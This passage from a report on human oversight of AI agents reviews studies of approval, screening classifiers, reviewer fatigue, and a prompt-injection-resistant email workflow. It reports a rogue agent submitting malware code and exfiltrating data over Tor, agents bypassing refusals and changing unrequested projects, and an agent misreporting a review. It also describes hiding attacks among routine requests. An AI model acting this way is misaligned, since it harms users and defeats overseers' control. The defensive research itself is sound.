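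The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's account credits the maintainer and also mentions a member of the public who found the code suspicious and opened it in a secure environment. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), citing Reuters, identifies that person as a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas. The student warned the maintainer that the proposed change contained a program for installing malware.

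Here people caught malicious content that was in plain view, despite active efforts to deceive them. But they were better placed than most overseers. They were examining one proposal from a stranger, and their only task was to decide whether to trust it. A user who has approved 50 requests from a familiar agent has much less reason for suspicion. More than one person was also looking at the project's code, and it is unclear whether the maintainer would have refused the proposal without the student's warning.

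The people running the agents did less well at first, missing the malicious proposal because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this evaluation as it ran. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then looked at what the agent had been doing and quickly found the proposal. AISI concludes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and rested "on human vigilance" rather than on a reliable technical barrier.

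One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of an agent's requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route. The developer couldn't tell whether the new route respected the earlier refusals. Another developer gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and the agent changed others as well. In an incident from Anthropic's internal log, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to a company computing cluster. None of these incidents involved a known injection, but the first shows that a person who refuses an agent's request may still not know whether the agent has complied.

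No collection of such stories can show how often overseers catch attacks, because a catch may make the news, as the student's did, while a successful attack may never be noticed. Suppose overseers catch 20 of 100 attacks and report half of those catches, and someone later discovers and reports 10 of the 80 attacks they missed. The public record would then contain 10 catches and 10 misses, a catch rate of 50% when the real one is 20%. If nobody discovered the missed attacks, the rate in the record would be 100%.

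## Tests of oversight designs

Overseers often miss manipulations, partly because of how developers set up the job. A developer can change which decisions reach a person, what the person sees, and what else checks the agent. Researchers have tested some of these changes on people. Support for the others comes from computer models, evidence from different jobs, or argument alone.

### Approving a plan

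When an agent asks about every step, most of its questions are routine. The user could instead approve a plan at the start. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how they divided the work and how closely they involved the person. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but people did not improve as much at stopping such actions once they were visible.

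Preventing problematic actions is worthwhile even if people get no better at catching them. The number of harmful actions that get through is

harmful actions attempted × (1 − catch rate)

If an agent attempts 20 harmful actions and the overseer stops 30% of them, 14 get through. Doubling the catch rate to 60% would cut that to 8, and halving the attempts instead would cut it to 7.

Participants' comments suggested that having the means to intervene wasn't enough, and that they also had to recognize that a risky moment called for their judgment. No strategy scored best on all of the participants' ratings.

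Approving a plan offers less protection against an injection that the agent reads afterwards. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a single action. A user who approves a plan to "reply to today's messages" can't see from it that one reply will go to a stranger. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) proposes that interfaces draw the user's attention to changes in the terms of the task, instead of asking about individual actions. A message to someone outside the original request would be such a change. This is still a proposal, and it depends on software that can recognise when the terms have changed.

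### Asking less often

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues, who found that 68% of 86 deployed systems ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a computer model to explore whether asking too often could make a system less safe. An AI guard scored 125 possible actions for risk and referred those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer, who tired after a certain number of requests. If n is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

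max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)]

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. The chance of catching one falls to 60% by the 45th request and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when referring everything |
|---|---|---|---|
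| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Extra requests do harm when they tire the reviewer so much that the reviewer catches fewer harmful requests overall. Suppose a reviewer sees 20 requests, four of them harmful, and catches three. The guard then starts referring another 80 requests, only one of them harmful, and the reviewer's catch rate drops to 40%, so the reviewer now catches only two of the five harmful requests.

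Turan says that this is a model, not a study of people. Its main result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and the exact percentages mean little outside the model. Two-thirds of the actions in the set were dangerous, far more than an overseer would normally see. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect and never falls below 20%, whereas Anthropic's paid testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. With reviewers that poor, the guard's judgment matters more than how many requests it refers to them.

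In the model, an attacker could also exploit the reviewer's tiredness by hiding one malicious action among routine ones. When the guard referred 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. When the guard referred 26%, the attack always failed until there were about 100. But referring fewer actions means relying more on the guard, and Turan's guard was so weak that it had to refer nearly everything to avoid letting any dangerous action through.

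It also isn't always clear which actions a guard should refer. When Turan had an AI model label the actions in the roles of three different reviewers, the cautious reviewer labeled 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one labeled 87 safe.

### Choosing the cases and the help

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested the simple rule of sending people the cases the AI is least sure about. The task was to judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, and people, by majority vote, 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%. Using people's answers for those 280 and the fact-checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

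Jain and colleagues then gave people different kinds of AI help with the difficult sentences. Search results and quotations raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. They helped when the AI's own conclusion was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right but worse than unaided people when it was wrong, so they gained little overall.

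The combined accuracy of people and AI reached 91.3% when people had search results and quotations, up from 89.3% in the first round. Practice may account for part of that rise, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, the combined accuracy was 90.3% when practised people worked without help. The quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

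A follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), concludes that the main obstacle is choosing the right cases and the right help, not people's raw accuracy. The choice of cases also affects how much work people must review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

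These results support showing an overseer who is approving a payment the email that led to it, without a label saying that the email looks safe. They give less support to using the AI's confidence to decide which actions to refer to the overseer, because nobody in the experiment was trying to deceive the AI, and an agent that has mistaken an injected instruction for its user's wishes may be fully confident. Referring every payment or message to a new recipient avoids that problem but gives the overseer more requests to review.

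### Clearer displays

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent's long record of its actions easier to check. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that browses the web.

In the first study, people supervised the agent with the standard display. One task was to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for a family visiting an aquarium, and 10 of 12 completed attempts were wrong. In the most common error, the agent couldn't find the price for a young person and made one up. This happened six times, and only three participants noticed.

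The second study compared three ways of summarising finished tasks. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, which may explain some of the gap. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable, and the flowchart emphasised the process most.

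For the third study, the researchers added the requirements and assumptions to the full record, with links to the relevant screenshots. Twelve new participants used both displays to judge finished tasks. The number of answers in each category below is calculated from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
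| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display made people faster at finding errors, but they found no more of them. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. People also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. With only 12 participants, the study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm, but its results give no reason to expect that the display helps people catch more errors.

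The design is also vulnerable to manipulation. The researchers prepared the list of requirements by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the display showed a green tick. In the competition scenario, where an agent posts a one-star review but reports five stars, such a display would reassure the user.

Making failures visible looks more promising. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people readily identified faulty code when an automatic check failed. In interviews before that experiment, one person recalled that finding a made-up citation "snapped me out of it". A program separate from the agent could compare each outgoing email with the user's request and show a failed check when the recipient doesn't match. This would expose some attacks that users might otherwise miss, but only those the programmer had foreseen.

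An interruption alone helps less, since people in the HAT-Lab experiment still missed most attacks after an alert. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes, drawing on research by Buçinca and colleagues, that interruptions help only if they make people think instead of click again out of habit.

### Automated screening first

Automatic classifiers don't get tired, which is one reason to have them check commands before a person does. Anthropic's figures from the experiment with 1,053 testers also show how its classifier and a person would have performed together.

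The classifier blocked 937 commands, and people blocked 143, including six that the classifier allowed. Together they would have blocked 943 commands (937 + 6) if either could stop a command alone, and 137 (143 − 6) if both had to object.

| Arrangement | Commands blocked | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 143 | 13.6% |
| Classifier alone | 937 | 89.0% |
| Either can block | 943 | 89.6% |
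| Both must object | 137 | 13.0% |

Adding human review to the classifier raised the catch rate by only 0.6 percentage points. People caught six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, or 5%. If their errors were independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16, or 13.6%. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The commands that fooled the classifier were probably harder for people too, so human review added less than people's overall catch rate suggests.

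The last row suggests a risk for products that ask users to confirm or overturn a block. People would presumably look harder at a command that a classifier had already stopped, so the real figure might be well above 13%. But a careless click could still undo a correct block. Anthropic doesn't let users approve some actions in auto mode, such as sending secrets outside the company. Users have to leave that mode or run the command themselves.

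The combined figures assume that people would behave the same way if a classifier were also screening commands. They might check less if they knew about it. They would also see fewer attacks, and rare targets are easy to miss. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous and the classifier stopped 89% of those, about one in 9,000 of the commands it let through would be dangerous.

The classifier also misses some attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks inserted into records of real coding work. It missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the strengthened version caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Anthropic cautions that these attacks were designed to find failures, so 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use.

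Another test, by Trajectory Labs, is weak evidence for the classifier because the models resisted nearly all of the attacks without it. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. When Anthropic's latest models ran without auto mode's safeguards, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average. Willison later described an outside researcher's report of successful attacks on auto mode.

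Anthropic's announcement gives no false alarm rate for the classifier. One customer, Gusto, had at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of those blocks were correct. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user. The user then has a reason to look closely, because something has already gone wrong.

### A redesign that worked in breast screening

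A Swedish trial of breast screening provides the strongest evidence that a redesign can raise detection. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women, whom the researchers randomly assigned to standard or AI-supported screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI-supported group, an AI system sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

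| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 of 420 (80.5%) | 262 of 355 (73.8%) |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The cancer counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). The catch rate rose while the false alarm rate didn't change, so the improvement didn't come just from recalling more women. Sensitivity, d′, rose from about 2.8 to 3.0. Interim results had also shown a 44% cut in the work of reading mammograms. Few of the other designs have both saved effort and improved detection.

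The benefit looks smaller when measured by the cancers that screening missed. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers than standard screening, but only 11 fewer women received a diagnosis between screenings (82 compared with 93), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial did meet its main goal of showing that AI-supported screening led to no more than 20% more of these later diagnoses. Some of the additional cancers found at screening might not otherwise have been diagnosed within the two-year follow-up, so the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% doesn't mean that many more women avoided a later diagnosis.

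Other trials mostly support using AI in screening but tested different arrangements. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which one radiologist plus an AI system found at least about as many cancers as two radiologists. In a Korean study, where a single radiologist reads each mammogram, AI support raised detection by 13.8%. The review calculates a pooled result for these two studies and the Swedish trial but advises against using it, because they addressed different questions.

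Overseers of AI agents work under quite different conditions from the radiologists in the Swedish trial. Cancer appeared in roughly seven or eight of every 1,000 women in the trial, while a visible injection may be far rarer. Radiologists look for the same disease in similar images all day, and later diagnoses reveal many of their misses. Those in the trial were moderately to highly experienced. An attacker, unlike a tumour, can also adapt to get past the AI.

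The trial also tested the sorting and the marking together, so it can't show which helped. The sorting seems easier to transfer to AI oversight. A company could have a separate AI model rate each of an agent's actions for risk, then have two people review the riskiest. Marking suspicious passages is less certain to help, since earlier attempts to highlight abnormalities for radiologists had mixed results.

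### Ideas from other kinds of work

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI agents weakens the skills that oversight requires. It proposes remedies including planted errors, breaks, rotation and second reviewers. The paper doesn't test them, but several have been tried in other jobs.

Planted test items help airports measure, and perhaps maintain, screeners' detection. A company could test an AI agent's overseers in a similar way by occasionally replacing the text of a harmless request with a harmful one, such as sending the customer list to an unknown address. Approving the harmful request would have no effect except to show the overseer that it was a test. Anthropic's experiment used the same substitution, so the method is practical. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed item could trigger a break, a change of task or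 retraining.

Such tests would take time to produce a reliable score. If an overseer catches about half of the planted items, the company needs

n ≈ 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 / 0.10)² ≈ 96

items to know the catch rate to within ten percentage points. At one a day, that takes more than four months of work. A company should also include strange but legitimate requests, so that it can count false alarms. It would need to vary the planted items, or overseers would learn to recognise the tests instead of the attacks. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the results for other purposes. Whether practice on planted items would help overseers catch a new kind of injection is an open question.

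Rotation and breaks address tiredness. Airports limit how long screeners work without a break, but a limit on the number of requests may suit oversight of AI agents better, because agents can work at very different speeds. Mitchell and colleagues propose moving people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it, which would also preserve their skills. But even if tiredness caused the whole drop in the catch rate during Anthropic's test sessions, perfect rotation would only keep the rate at its early level of about 17%. Each new overseer would also have to learn what the agent has been doing, and may not know what the user originally wanted.

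Specific instructions had a much larger effect among radiologists, who reported a breast mass far more often when the question named it. An approval screen could ask a similarly specific question, such as "Did you request a message to this person?" Mitchell and colleagues suggest broader questions, such as what the overseer is assuming when they approve an action, but the radiology result supports those less. An overseer who sees the same question 50 times a day may soon answer it by habit, so it makes sense to ask it only for serious actions. The next step would be to test whether the question still works after several weeks.

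A second reviewer catches some of what the first misses, but less than you would expect from a simple calculation. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* analysed about 258,000 Danish mammograms. The first reader alone found 63.7% of cancers, and double reading, with a further decision when the readers disagreed, found 73.9%. Two equally good readers with unrelated errors would have found about 87% if either could recall a woman for further tests. Some cancers are probably hard for everyone to detect, and some that one reader spotted may also have been dismissed in the further decision.

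When two people oversee an agent, the second should decide before seeing the first person's answer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a similar precaution in another part of ScreenTrustCAD's design. An AI system read each mammogram as a third reader, and the radiologists didn't see its result. If its risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. Having a second person review an agent's actions doubles the cost of review, so most companies could afford it only for a few actions. Mitchell and colleagues add that an overseer shouldn't benefit from the approval, which would rule out many users who now approve their own agents' actions.

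They also propose that overseers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. This should reduce the recommendation's influence on their view, but it takes effort. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI.

### A workflow for an email agent

Suppose Maya, who works for a small company, asks an agent to list the day's urgent emails, draft replies and set up an out-of-office message. Her inbox contains two attacks from earlier examples. One email tells the agent to hide a notice about a deadline, and another tells it to send her resignation to the chief executive. The following workflow combines the more promising designs, though nobody has tested them together.

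Before opening any email, the agent writes a plan based only on Maya's request, and she approves it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* describes a way of making such a plan binding. A trusted planner writes the steps in advance, with branches for the situations the agent may encounter, so text that the agent reads later can't add steps. Maya's plan lets the agent read messages, list them and write drafts. It doesn't let the agent mark messages as read, so that part of the first attack fails even if Maya notices nothing.

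The planted text might still cause the agent to leave the deadline out of its summary. An ordinary program, which doesn't follow instructions in emails, therefore lists the sender and subject of every unread message beside the summary. The list gives Maya a chance to spot the omission, though she may still miss it.

While the agent works, a separate classifier checks the emails and the agent's proposed actions. The classifier can block an action without asking Maya, and she can stop one that it allows. The company doesn't ask her to confirm every block, because she could click out of habit and let an attack through.

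The agent only prepares drafts. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts and trial runs wherever a task permits them, and closer checks for actions that could do more harm. Maya reviews routine replies together, but each payment, attachment or message that isn't a reply gets its own screen. The screen shows the recipient, the full text and the email that led to the draft, but not the agent's opinion that the action is safe.

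If the resignation letter gets this far, Maya sees it addressed to the chief executive, beside a question asking whether she requested a message to that person. The system preselects neither "yes" nor "no". If she approves the letter, the system holds it for ten minutes so she can cancel if she made a mistake. A large payment also needs approval from a colleague who can't see Maya's answer.

Once a week, the system shows Maya a planted request and tells her afterwards whether she caught it. On other days, it shows her an unusual but legitimate request. With only one planted request a week, it would take years to measure Maya's own catch rate precisely, but the company could learn how well its staff do as a group.

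As an invented example, suppose attackers make 100 attempts to have the agent send something harmful, and the plan prevents 50. If the classifier stops 80% of the rest, 10 reach Maya. If she catches 30% of those, 7 get through. Doubling her catch rate would reduce that to 4, while removing the classifier instead would raise it to 35. The attacks that reach Maya would probably be harder to recognise than average, so her catch rate might be lower than in a test with obvious attacks.

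The workflow makes the agent less convenient because it can't answer an urgent message while Maya is asleep and has to come back to her if a task needs a step that the plan left out. A fair trial would randomly assign some staff to this workflow and others to ordinary approval, and include both harmful and harmless requests. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring what people detect, how well they intervene and recover from errors, how long they take and how much mental effort they need. The trial should also run for months, with long stretches without a planted attack, because a workflow that works in the first week may fail once Maya stops expecting anything to go wrong.
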